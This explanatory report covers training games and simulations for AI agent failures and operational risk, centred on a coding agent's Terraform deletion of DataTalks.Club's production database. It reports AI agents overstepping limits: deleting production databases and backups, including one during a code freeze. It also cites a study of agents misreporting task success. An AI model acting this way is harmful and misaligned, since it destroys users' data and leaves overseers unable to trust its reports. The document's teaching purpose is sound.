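# Games and Simplified Simulations for Teaching AI Safety and Operational Risk

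## What simulations of AI failures are and how they are built

A simulation of an AI failure is an exercise in which people decide what to do about a misbehaving AI system, with little or no harm to anyone outside the exercise. Some are browser games that last a minute. Others bring government officials together in a room, or have a company's engineers repair a fault that colleagues planted. Schools, software teams and governments use them for much the same reason that airlines use flight simulators: any one person encounters few real failures, and it is better to start learning before one happens. Designers borrow most of their methods from older fields, mainly interactive fiction, medical training and emergency planning.

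### What an agent can break

Many of these exercises concern AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools, for instance to run commands or change files. For example, a programmer might ask an agent in ordinary language to repair a failing test. The model proposes a command, a program on the programmer's machine runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command, until it reports that the task is done.

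At some steps, the agent may show an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission before it acts. According to company figures quoted in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new default, an "auto mode" in which software first tries to judge whether a command is safe, as scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports. Users now presumably see fewer individual commands and more finished work.

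The harm from a bad command depends on where it runs. A production system is the live system that real users depend on, and deleting its database can stop a business, whereas a deleted test database takes a few minutes to restore.

Operational risk is the chance of loss from the everyday running of an organisation, through causes such as a wrong command, a missing safeguard, a failed machine or a colleague who did not notice a problem. For a team that lets agents act on a production system, the risk depends on what the agent's credentials allow it to reach, how fast it acts, whether anyone would notice in time and whether the team could undo the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9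 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage that followed lasted 30 hours. The deletion was too fast for anyone to supervise as it happened, so any protection needed to be in place beforehand.

A written rule may not be enough either. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Other failures are harder to notice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them. A team that runs a hundred sessions a day would have about two such sessions daily if its agents behaved like the ones in the sample.

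### Stories that branch

In a decision-tree simulation, each choice leads to a scene the author wrote in advance, until the player reaches an ending. One example is Nell Watson's *AI Guardians*, a free illustrated story set in a fictional technology company. The player takes on eight roles, and in one of them audits an agent that has learned to deceive and chooses when to shut it down.

The trouble with this format is arithmetic. Give the player two options at every choice, let no paths rejoin, and the number of endings doubles each time:

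2 × 2 × … × 2 (ten times) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If a story has ten choices in a row, with two options at each, and every option leads to its own scene, the author must write 2,047 scenes, including the opening and endings. Any one player sees 11 of them. With three options at each choice, there are 59,049 endings. Christina Lassheikki, who writes about narrative design, also says that the amount to write grows exponentially if every option leads to its own content.

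Authors therefore prune the tree, and *Standard Patterns in Choice-Based Games* (Sam Kabo Ashwell, 2015) catalogues the ways they do it. Ashwell calls the unpruned tree a "time cave": play is short, and most players miss much of the content even after several attempts. A "gauntlet" has one main thread, with side branches that end in death, lead back or quickly rejoin. A gauntlet of ten choices with one fatal option each needs only 21 scenes and has 11 endings. A "branch and bottleneck" story lets paths separate, then brings them together at events that every version shares. For earlier choices to matter after the paths merge, the program has to record them. *AI Guardians* does this, and decisions in one role change how the others play out.

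Pruning makes a story less useful for training because it limits which actions a player can take and when. Suppose a story about a runaway agent first offers "read the logs" or "restart the server", and offers "revoke the agent's credentials" only in the next scene. A player who would have revoked the credentials first cannot do so. This hardly matters in a novel, but much of the work in a real incident is deciding what to do first without a list of options.

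In *Notes on building debugging puzzles*, Julia Evans explains why she chose interactive stories to help people diagnose faults in computer networks. She first considered a flowchart, but she could not remember one that had ever helped her, and there were too many possible faults to cover, whereas a story needs to cover only one. Each of her puzzles has a single specific bug, ideally one she has met herself, and takes about five minutes. She built them in Twine, a tool for making interactive stories.

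The player picks a diagnostic tool, sees the command and its actual output, and types an interpretation into a text box. The next page gives the correct reading and highlights the relevant parts of the output. Evans considered telling players what the output meant, but decided against it because reading the output is one of the hardest parts of debugging. She produces the output by reproducing the bug on a real or virtual machine and running the commands there. She includes some red herrings because real debugging is full of them.

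The player always finds the bug eventually. Evans defends this by arguing that a wrong guess in debugging only wastes time. That seems right while the player is only inspecting the system, but it no longer holds when actions change the system, and an agent with write access to a production database makes such changes constantly.

Evans counts maybe 180 messages from players who said they enjoyed the puzzles, but enjoyment is weak evidence of learning. The most common complaint was that players wanted to try something she had not offered, such as looking at the log file. A few found the puzzles too linear. She adds missing options one at a time by watching people play, asking what else they wanted to try, running that command on the machine with the bug, and pasting in the result.

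### Rules in place of scenes

A state-machine simulation tracks a set of conditions and changes them by fixed rules as the player acts. Suppose an agent is deleting tables from a live database. The program tracks four facts: whether the agent is running, whether its database key works, whether the backup is intact, and how many tables remain. One rule removes a table every minute while the agent is running and the key works. Another disables the key when the player revokes it. A third brings the tables back if the player restores an intact backup. The designer doesn't have to write a separate scene for a player who revokes the key in the fourth minute and restores the backup in the sixth, because the rules determine the outcome.

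Ten yes-or-no conditions describe 1,024 situations, as many as the tree above has endings. But the designer writes rules for perhaps a few dozen actions. The player can take these actions in any order but cannot do anything the rules leave out.

Incident trainers for software engineers use this mechanism. One is the browser game YouBrokeProd, whose inner workings are described in Steven Leggett's *How I Turned My Worst On-Call Nightmare Into a Browser Game*. MEDIC, one of the research games in Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games*, is a similar medical game. A simulated patient's health declines until the player treats the illness or the patient dies. Each test takes a set time to return a result, so the player has to weigh being more certain against letting the patient get sicker. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving and wants to check one more log before stopping it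 faces a similar tradeoff.

Resource-management games also run on rules, but the player has to divide something scarce among competing needs. In Firechief, another of the Carnegie Mellon games, a fire spreads across a landscape in real time while the player directs a limited number of helicopters and fire trucks, which run out of water and have to refill. The score is the percentage of the landscape that has not burned. Some allocations are better than others, but there is no hidden fault to find. Games about running an AI laboratory are generally of this type.

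### Other people, and the real system

In a role-play, participants take on somebody else's job, and much of what happens to each of them results from what the others do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one in which players act as senior US national security officials and advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Without being scripted to disagree, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent.

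A language model can do some of the work that other people would do in a simulation. In Carnegie Mellon's phishing trainer, the player sorts emails into fraudulent and harmless, and a chatbot discusses the answers. Unlike a decision tree, the chatbot can reply to whatever the player types. But the designer cannot check every reply in advance, so the chatbot may give the player a wrong explanation.

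In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an unfolding scenario, usually in their own job roles. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) defines it as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an "informal, stress-free environment". Participants don't use any equipment, according to the American standards quoted in JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*. The facilitator decides the consequences by reading out the next stage and adding "injects", which are pieces of news that arrive partway through.

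The sample exercise in the UK government's *Exercising Best Practice* (2025) opens on the Tuesday after a bank holiday. In the first turn, staff lose access to one computer system after another while some of the managers who would normally make decisions are absent. Then, in an inject, a senior manager orders everyone to log off. The second turn jumps 24 hours, to the morning after intruders have wrecked an office. The break-in happens whatever the players decided on Tuesday, so a tabletop exercise is closer to a fixed sequence of events than it may feel to the players.

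A simulation can combine several formats. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable rival appeared whose weights anyone could download, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. AI companies also plan for worst-case scenarios, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October.

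In a live drill, a team responds to a staged fault with its real tools and procedures instead of talking through a response, and how the real system behaves determines what happens next. Google Cloud describes drills in which the company takes down parts of its own production services. The organisers use capacity that is not needed at the time, and they stop the drill if the engineers cannot find a fix quickly.

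An article in Communications of the ACM describes a drill in which a simulated earthquake knocked out a data centre near Google's headquarters. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters campus. The outage then broke the authentication systems in ways many had not foreseen, and most teams could not log in to their workstations at all. Someone scripting the drill would probably not have known to include this failure.

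### Fidelity and transfer

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real situation. *The Role of Transfer in Designing Games and Simulations for Health* (Kuipers, Terlouw and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes physical, functional and psychological fidelity. For someone learning to supervise an agent, physical fidelity means the screen looks like the one at work. Functional fidelity, or more plainly "task fidelity", means the learner does the same things with the same information, such as reading raw command output and typing a reply. Psychological fidelity means the learner feels similar pressure and doubt.

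A game can have one kind without the others. In *Underground*, a training game for keyhole surgery, players rescue little robots from a mine. The screen shows nothing medical, but the controls require the same hand movements as the surgery.

*The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* (Engström, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2016) describes fidelity as a concept without a clear definition. It defines psychological fidelity as the degree to which trainees accept the simulation as real, which is not quite the same as feeling pressure. The paper also cites a proposal to replace the term "fidelity" with physical resemblance and "functional task alignment".

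Transfer means applying something learned in training to a different setting. It is near if the settings are alike and far if they are not. A developer shows near transfer if they learn in a browser game to refuse a command that reads cloud passwords, then refuse the same command from a coding agent the next day. The same developer shows far transfer if they later oversee an agent that handles customer refunds, with no command line involved, and stop it because it has asked for the full customer list to settle one complaint.

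Kuipers and colleagues describe two ways designers can try to make learning transfer from training to the job. The first is to make the training resemble the job, since the closer the resemblance, the more should carry over. The second is to use metaphor, where the learner takes an idea from a setting that looks nothing like the job, sometimes with a discussion afterwards to help make the connection.

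### Where views part

People who build and study these exercises disagree about how realistic the exercises need to be. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that checklists and response plans are not enough and that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises. Several of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed treat psychological fidelity as more important for learning than literally copying the real world.

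Another question is how surprise affects an exercise. CISA wants a stress-free setting, while Google's organisers blocked the workaround their engineers had just used.

A game that simulates an AI failure may be realistic or surprising and still not change how players later supervise an agent. The scalex.dev author, who built a game about approval prompts, wants developers to understand the risks better but recommends restricting what agents can reach rather than relying on developers' vigilance.

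A simplification may also cause negative training, which makes later performance worse by teaching a response that is wrong in the real situation. For example, a player who has learned that wrong guesses only waste time could keep guessing on a real system, where one wrong guess could delete the backups.

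## A real database deletion and the game made from it

On the evening of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live system behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, got the database back about a day later. In March, Steven Leggett turned the incident into a scenario for his browser game YouBrokeProd. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* sets out the timeline and Grigorev's reasoning at each step, in enough detail to compare the game with the event.

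### Terraform and its state file

Terraform is a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. An engineer lists the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform creates them at a cloud provider, in this case Amazon Web Services (AWS). The command `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything Terraform manages.

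Terraform tracks what it manages in a state file, which links each item in the description to a real object at the provider. *Purpose of Terraform State*, from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, gives the example of a server named "foo" in the description that the state file links to the machine with the ID i-abcd1234. If the file has no entry for "foo", Terraform treats the server as not yet built, because it doesn't search the account for a matching machine. By default the file is stored in the folder where someone ran Terraform, but HashiCorp recommends that teams keep it in shared storage.

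The same destroy command can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on which state file is in the folder. Grigorev's folder went through three versions in about an hour:

| When | What the state file listed | What `destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| After an interrupted `apply` | Some newly created duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked an archive | The course platform | The course platform |

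### The evening, decision by decision

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, onto AWS, where he already ran the course platform with Terraform. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the new project separate. He knew this would cost perhaps $5–10 a month for a second private network, and he thought sharing the existing setup was a sensible way to save money on a system he knew well. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that running `apply` on that project felt natural. In hindsight, sharing exposed the course database to any mistake on the new site, though it would usually have saved him a few dollars and done no harm.

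He started at about 10 PM on a new laptop. He assumed the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on his old computer. He let the agent run `plan` and then `apply` in a mode that skips approval prompts. The plan listed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected, and by the time he realized this, the agent was already creating them. He stopped it and asked why there were so many, and it answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He could have told the agent to wait after `plan`, since the two commands are separate so that users can review changes before applying them. But he did notice the problem and correctly identify its cause.

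To remove the duplicates that now existed, he told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. He could instead have deleted the duplicates himself, or fetched the old state file first and compared. In the Rootly interview, he adds that he explicitly told the agent not to touch production and to show him the list first. He then saw the agent report that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded correct to him.

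Meanwhile Grigorev went to the old computer, archived the Terraform folder with its state file, and moved the archive to the new laptop. The clean-up was still running, but he thought it had finished and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the one listing the duplicates, and Grigorev didn't notice. He could have waited or put the archive somewhere else. This is recognizable as the turning point only in hindsight, because fetching the old state file was the right fix for the problem he had just diagnosed.

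At about 11 PM the agent reported that it couldn't finish the job as it had been doing it and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev saw this and thought the reasoning was sound, because Terraform had created the duplicates and so should remove them. He would have been right if the state file had been in the folder, as he believed. He could have stopped the agent or asked for a preview. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes `terraform plan -destroy`, which shows what a destroy would remove without removing it. The list would have included the course database. He let the agent go ahead. When he next checked the course platform, it was down, and the database, private network and servers were gone.

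At first he was calm, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM. Then he found no backups in his account. The event log showed that AWS had made the last one, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry, and he couldn't tell whether the backup was gone or only hidden. When a customer deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automated backups unless the customer chooses to keep them. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that customers can't recover those backups, but that support staff may be able to restore a database deleted by accident for up to six days.

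Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and he got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS had found a copy of the database that he couldn't see. A phone call lasting up to an hour didn't resolve the problem, so the support engineer passed it to an internal team. The database was back at around 10 PM on Friday, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

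As a decision tree, the evening looks like this:

```
1. Add the new site to the course platform's Terraform setup?
├─ No  → mistakes on the new site can't reach the courses
└─ Yes
   2. Let the agent run apply straight after plan?
   ├─ No  → he reads the plan and finds the missing state file
   └─ Yes → he stops it partway; some duplicates exist
      3. Who removes the duplicates?
      ├─ Grigorev, from a checked list → slow but safe
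      └─ The agent
         4. Mention the archive before the clean-up ends?
         ├─ No  → the state file still lists only duplicates
         └─ Yes → (unseen) production state file takes its place
            5. The agent announces terraform destroy
            ├─ Stop it or ask for a preview → production survives
            └─ Let it run → production and its backups deleted
               6. No backups visible
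               ├─ Give up → 2.5 years of coursework lost
               └─ Pay for support → restored in about 24 hours
```

It resembles a reversed gauntlet, in which the first five side branches lead to safety and the main thread leads to the deletion. Six choices give seven endings, so the story would be short.

The line marked "unseen" is harder to write because the player makes no choice there. If the author shows the agent unpacking the archive in its own scene, an alert player will stop the destroy command, which makes the game much easier than the real incident was. If the author hides it, the player's only reason to refuse at step 5 is a general habit of previewing deletions. When a reader asked Grigorev whether an automatic check before delete operations would have prevented the loss, he replied that it would most likely have happened anyway, because he saw the destroy command and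 was fine with it.

Step 5 is also less of a choice than it appears in the tree. Grigorev writes that he "didn't stop" the agent, and in his timeline he mentions an auto-approve command, which skips Terraform's own request for confirmation. In the interview, he remembers that the agent suggested the command and he agreed. A branching story normally waits for the player to click, but with approval prompts off, the agent probably didn't need an answer, and doing nothing was enough to let the deletion happen.

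### The playable version

Leggett announced his version on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The screen shows a terminal on one side and an AI agent on the other, and the player works through the recovery in about 10 to 15 minutes. This scenario was one of ten at the time. In April, *Free Incident War Rooms for Team Training SRE/DevOps* (cdnsteve, 2026) advertised a version for teams, and the later *YouBrokeProd* (cdnsteve) gives the number of scenarios as more than 420.

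The game is a state-machine simulation. For each scenario, Leggett writes a set of commands and the output each one produces. When the player types a command, the program looks for a match, allowing some different spellings of the same command, and prints the prepared output. Some commands also unlock a clue. The player then submits a diagnosis and moves to the repair phase if it is correct or loses points if it is wrong. Leggett wanted a real investigation and "not a multiple choice test", but the sample code he published uses a fixed list of possible diagnoses with one marked correct.

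Players can double their score by beating a target time. A correct diagnosis on the first attempt adds 50%, and using fewer commands than the author's best path adds 25%. Leggett reports a 9% win rate for the Terraform scenario. He doesn't say how many attempts were made or where players failed, so the figure could reflect a realistic problem or just an obscure one.

He found the log output the hardest part to write because it had to be realistic enough to teach something and still solvable in 15 minutes. He wants a working engineer to recognise the pattern and people without ten years' experience to be able to finish. In his example of a full disk, the player runs a standard command that reports disk space, and the game prints a realistic table followed by a siren symbol and the words "CRITICAL: /var is 100% full!". The real command prints only the table, so the engineer has to spot the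 100%. Julia Evans copies output from a machine with the actual bug and leaves the player to spot the problem.

### What the game keeps and what it drops

| | The incident | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A terminal and an agent | A terminal and an agent |
| Setup | Local state file, no deletion protection, archive from the old computer | The same kind of setup |
| How it begins | A routine website move | The player clicks to start an incident |
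| The state-file swap | Happens unnoticed during other work | Has already happened |
| Time of day | 10 PM until about 2 AM, then the next day | Whenever the player likes |
| Duration | About 24 hours | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Help | A paid support contract and a long wait | Hints in the game |
| What is at stake | 2.5 years of students' work | A score |

The game is closest to the incident in task fidelity, at least for the investigation after the loss. The player types commands and reads output, as Grigorev did when he looked for his backups. Someone who has never used Terraform might well learn what a state file does by playing the game.

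Once Grigorev had contacted AWS, he could do little to bring the data back himself. He rebuilt other parts of the system and created an empty database, but recovering the data depended on whether AWS still had a copy and could restore it. He may have been lucky to get it back. In the Hacker News discussion of the postmortem, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a commenter called otterley, who had worked at AWS for many years, wrote that the company was almost never able to recover data that customers had deleted. A player who solves the scenario in twelve minutes has practised an investigation, but has not had to wait most of a day while planning what to tell the students if the data never came back.

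Leggett recognises part of this gap. He writes that the terminal version captures the commands "but not the cognitive load", since in a real incident ten things seem to be wrong at once. He then built the Situation Room, a 3D mode with a system map, a stream of alerts, falling revenue and music that he says stresses even him. Its first scenario, a payment failure on Cyber Monday, is probably a fair picture of an outage at a large retailer. Grigorev's night was much quieter. He wasn't worried until he found the backups missing, and after that he had one enormous problem and could do little about it.

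The efficiency bonus also discourages the kind of check that would have helped him, unless the author counts such checks as part of the best path. The bonus goes to players who run fewer commands, and at 11 PM he needed to run one more, the preview.

### Did the agent warn him?

When Leggett announced the game, he wrote that the agent had flagged the risk at multiple points and that the human had approved the destroy command anyway. But Grigorev's account contains only one warning, the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate, which came before any of the trouble. The agent later explained why the list of new resources was so long, but only because Grigorev asked. At the step that deleted the database, the agent proposed the command and argued for it without giving any warning.

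The difference changes the scenario's lesson. If the agent warned repeatedly and a stubborn human overruled it, the obvious lesson is to listen to the agent. That would have prevented Grigorev's first mistake, but he made his last one by following the agent's advice. He needed a way to check the agent's proposal that didn't depend on how sensible it sounded.

### Hindsight in scenarios built from postmortems

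Leggett starts from real postmortems because he thinks made-up scenarios feel like trivia. That is a good reason, but the writer of a postmortem already knows how the incident ended. Grigorev gives the unpacking of the archive its own paragraph, under a heading about what actually happened. On the night, it was one of many steps an agent took while he was busy with another computer. Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents, warns that once people know the outcome, the events before it seem as though they should have stood out at the time.

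Some comments in dsr12's thread read that way. The commenter fny wrote that `terraform destroy` "obviously nukes the DB". The command does that if the production state file is in the folder, but Grigorev didn't know the file was there. The same commenter blamed the unpacked archive for the surprising list of new resources, but the missing state file had caused that before the archive was unpacked. So fny found the danger obvious but got the order of events wrong, even with the whole story available to read at leisure.

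Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who knew how an episode had ended overestimated what they would have known without being told. Later evidence is mixed. A database of repeat studies, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.60, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between groups, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

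Some of the criticism of Grigorev doesn't depend on hindsight. Another commenter, grizmaldi, pointed out that the whole purpose of separating `plan` and `apply` is to read the plan before applying it. That would have been good advice even if nothing had gone wrong that evening, as would previewing a destroy command or testing that a backup can be restored. "Don't mention an archive while the agent is still cleaning up" depends on hindsight, since hardly anyone would have thought of it beforehand. A scenario writer could reasonably score players on the first kind of advice and leave out the second.

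Retellings make the problem worse because each one gives a different cause or ending. Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone produced only duplicates. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), states that Grigorev lost the data, although AWS restored it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* mentions the restoration but calls the state file "outdated". The file was older than the one it replaced, but it listed the production system accurately enough for the command to delete it. A game built from any one of these accounts would teach something slightly different.

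Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* (1999) that the search for causes tends to stop at whoever was closest to the accident and could have acted differently. A decision tree has this tendency built in, because every branch is something the player might have done. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, but he also says the database was too easy to delete, and he has since added several safeguards.

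### Noticing a problem and diagnosing one

In YouBrokeProd, the player takes over when the database is already gone and everyone knows it, and has to find out why and repair it. Grigorev's most serious difficulty came earlier, when the system was still running and he had no reason to think it was in danger.

Research on other occupations treats these as separate skills. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) use the term "problem detection" for how people start to worry that things are going wrong and that they may have to act. They studied 52 incidents and interviewed surgeons and wildland firefighters, and they emphasise the role of expertise. Klein, Crandall and colleagues (2005) distinguish detecting a problem from trying to identify it. They add that the first sign can be the absence of something, such as a missing safeguard. Researchers running controlled studies of problem solving often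 give participants the problem, much as an incident trainer does, so participants don't have to detect it.

None of those 52 incidents involved an AI agent, but the distinction fits what happened to Grigorev. He detected the first problem himself, from a list that was far too long, and diagnosed it within minutes. He had much less evidence of the second. He had asked to see a list before the agent deleted anything, but when the agent switched to `terraform destroy`, there was no new list. That was his best clue, and a missing list is easy to overlook late in the evening when the work seems nearly done.

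A player could become very good at the recovery scenario and still let the same command run the following week. To let players practise noticing the command, the game would have to start at ten o'clock with the website move and give no hint of trouble. The clean-up would also have to finish safely in most sessions, or players would learn to stop the agent every time. This version would be much duller and hard to sell as five minutes of excitement in a system emergency.

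## The case for simple games

Alexey Grigorev took on a hidden risk for a small saving when he ran two websites from one Terraform setup. A game could teach that tradeoff without a terminal or a state file. It would need a cheap but risky option, a safe option that costs more, and enough turns for the risky one to go wrong.

People who make games like this want players to understand why sensible people take the risk, and they think a game can teach that better than an explanation can. They don't expect players to learn which command to type.

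### Choosing first and paying later

An explanation of a risk usually reveals the outcome, so readers judge each choice with hindsight. In a game, the player has to choose without knowing the outcome. The risky option is faster or cheaper, and it works for several turns. When the harm occurs, the player can look back and see that the rules rewarded every choice that led to it.

Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each can either check its work carefully or rush. Winning is worth 100 to a lab and losing is worth nothing. If both check, each has an even chance of winning, but there is a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. If only one lab rushes, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk of disaster rises to 30%. If both rush, their chances are even again, but the risk rises to 50%.

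| Your expected result | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You check | 45 | 14 |
| You rush | 56 | 25 |

A lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does, yet when both rush, each gets 25 instead of the 45 it would get if both checked. This result depends on the invented numbers. If a lab counted disaster as −100 instead of zero, it would do better by checking whatever its rival did.

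A game is probably still useful even though this table takes only about a minute to follow, because a reader can agree with every figure and still expect to be the exception. A player who checked carefully for two rounds, lost both and rushed in the third has learned how they respond to the race as well as how it works.

### The beer game

The best-known older example is the beer distribution game, which isn't about AI. Four players run a supply chain as a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they ship beer to whoever ordered it from them, then decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. The factory decides how much to brew instead. Holding stock costs money, running out costs more, and deliveries take weeks. The players want to keep the total cost down, but they can't discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

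In the standard version, customers buy four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Demand changes only that once, but orders and stocks along the chain usually swing wildly. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published as a journal article in 1989), Sterman traced the swings to players looking at how much beer they have when they order and forgetting how much is already on its way.

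Sterman compares this to someone in a restaurant who orders dinner every time the waiter passes, because they are still hungry, and stops only when the first meal arrives. The rule he fitted to the players' decisions can be written like this:

```
order = expected sales
        + a × (target stock − stock)
        + b × (target on order − on order)
        (never less than zero)
```

Here *a* and *b* are the fractions of each gap that the player tries to close in one week. A player who forgets about beer that is already on its way has a *b* near zero.

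Suppose, for example, that a shop wants 12 cases of beer in stock, waits three weeks for each delivery, and sees weekly sales jump from 4 cases to 8 in week 1. Two shopkeepers try to close the whole gap in stock at once (*a* = 1). One ignores the beer on order (*b* = 0). The other counts it (*b* = 1) and aims to have two weeks' sales already on the way before placing each new order.

| Week | Ignores beer on order: orders | Stock | Counts beer on order: orders | Stock |
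|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The careful shopkeeper places one large order and is back to normal by week 4. The other has 32 cases by week 7, orders nothing for four weeks, and has an empty storeroom again in week 12. Customers buy 8 cases every week. The shop's supplier, who sees only the orders, would reasonably think demand had soared and then vanished, and would vary its own orders even more.

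Most of the people in Sterman's experiment blamed outside events for swings they had produced themselves. The mistake is understandable, since each of them was responding sensibly to what they could see, and the trouble always seemed to come from somebody else's orders.

The best argument for teaching this error in a simple setting is that people make the same error in other settings. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, people managing investment in a simulated economy also produced large cycles. He finds the pattern in real production and distribution systems too, and notes that cooks burn food by forgetting the heat still in an electric ring. Grigorev's mistake with the archive was similar because the clean-up he had ordered was still under way.

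Ordering beer is very different from noticing that, though, and the experiment measured how people order, not whether playing made them better at anything afterwards. Sterman suspects that the habit of blaming outside events hinders learning. A player who leaves without discussing the game may well believe that customers are fickle. Players probably learn the lesson when somebody shows them what customers actually bought. *The Beer Distribution Game* (Goodwin and Franklin, 1994), which describes using the game to teach systems thinking to managers, includes advice on how to discuss the results.

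### Games about AI laboratories

Several recent browser games apply the same idea to AI companies. In *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs a small AI lab. If it grows too slowly, a rival takes its resources. If it grows fast without enough work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, everybody loses. Later, the player can support or oppose a safety framework for the industry. If the framework passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down, but the pressure to keep building remains because the world has by then come to rely on the lab's medicines and materials.

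The designer, who signs as Nick, made the game for a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Nick hopes players will share it with friends and relatives who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters, because "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't." As the player's AI becomes more powerful, the game's interface starts to misbehave, which Nick intended to be a little unsettling. Nick also says that the game is "not a simulation" and that it trades some realism for fun.

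In *AI Lab*, the player buys computing power and trains models, trying to deploy something useful before the money runs out. The models' alignment decays, so the player also has to maintain it. The first phase takes about 20 minutes. The game's developer finds most explanations of alignment abstract and wanted players to feel why a lab would cut corners. Rival labs and regulators were planned for a later phase, so the first version is more about commercial pressure than about a race.

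In *Project Basilisk*, the player is the chief executive of a lab in a world where only the first to build human-level AI counts. The player can cut safety work, ignore where training data came from, or overlook warning signs that might worry investors. The developer followed one rule, "the mechanics are the message", meaning that players should learn the moral from what they do rather than be told it.

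Early figures from *Project Basilisk* show a practical difficulty with this. Nearly two-thirds of the people who started the game left within five minutes. Fewer than 1% had finished it after a day, though it was planned to take about 80 minutes and some players may have only paused. Almost half of those who dropped out had clicked around without working out what to do, so the developer added a tutorial. Players who took it finished at four times the rate of those who didn't, but this may be partly because people willing to take a tutorial are probably more patient.

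A game that relies on delayed consequences can't make its main point at the start, as an essay can. Someone who quits after five minutes has felt the temptation but hasn't seen the consequences, and if anything has practised growing an AI lab as fast as possible.

The developer considered making the game easier to like by simplifying the mechanics, removing any way to lose, and letting the player be both safe and fast. These changes would probably have kept more people playing, but they would have removed the conflict the game was about. The developer decided against them and accepted a smaller audience, which gave mostly very high or very low ratings.

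### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise that covers similar ground. Its players race to build "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each on average.

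Usually 8 to 12 people play, in teams of two or three. Some teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the others play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

Each turn, a team gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart showing which advances are needed for others. Teams can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using each team's budget, its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, and sometimes dice.

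New AI products create problems that somebody has to deal with. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The United States holds an election every second turn. If a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. When several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and one unsafe result is enough for the story to end badly.

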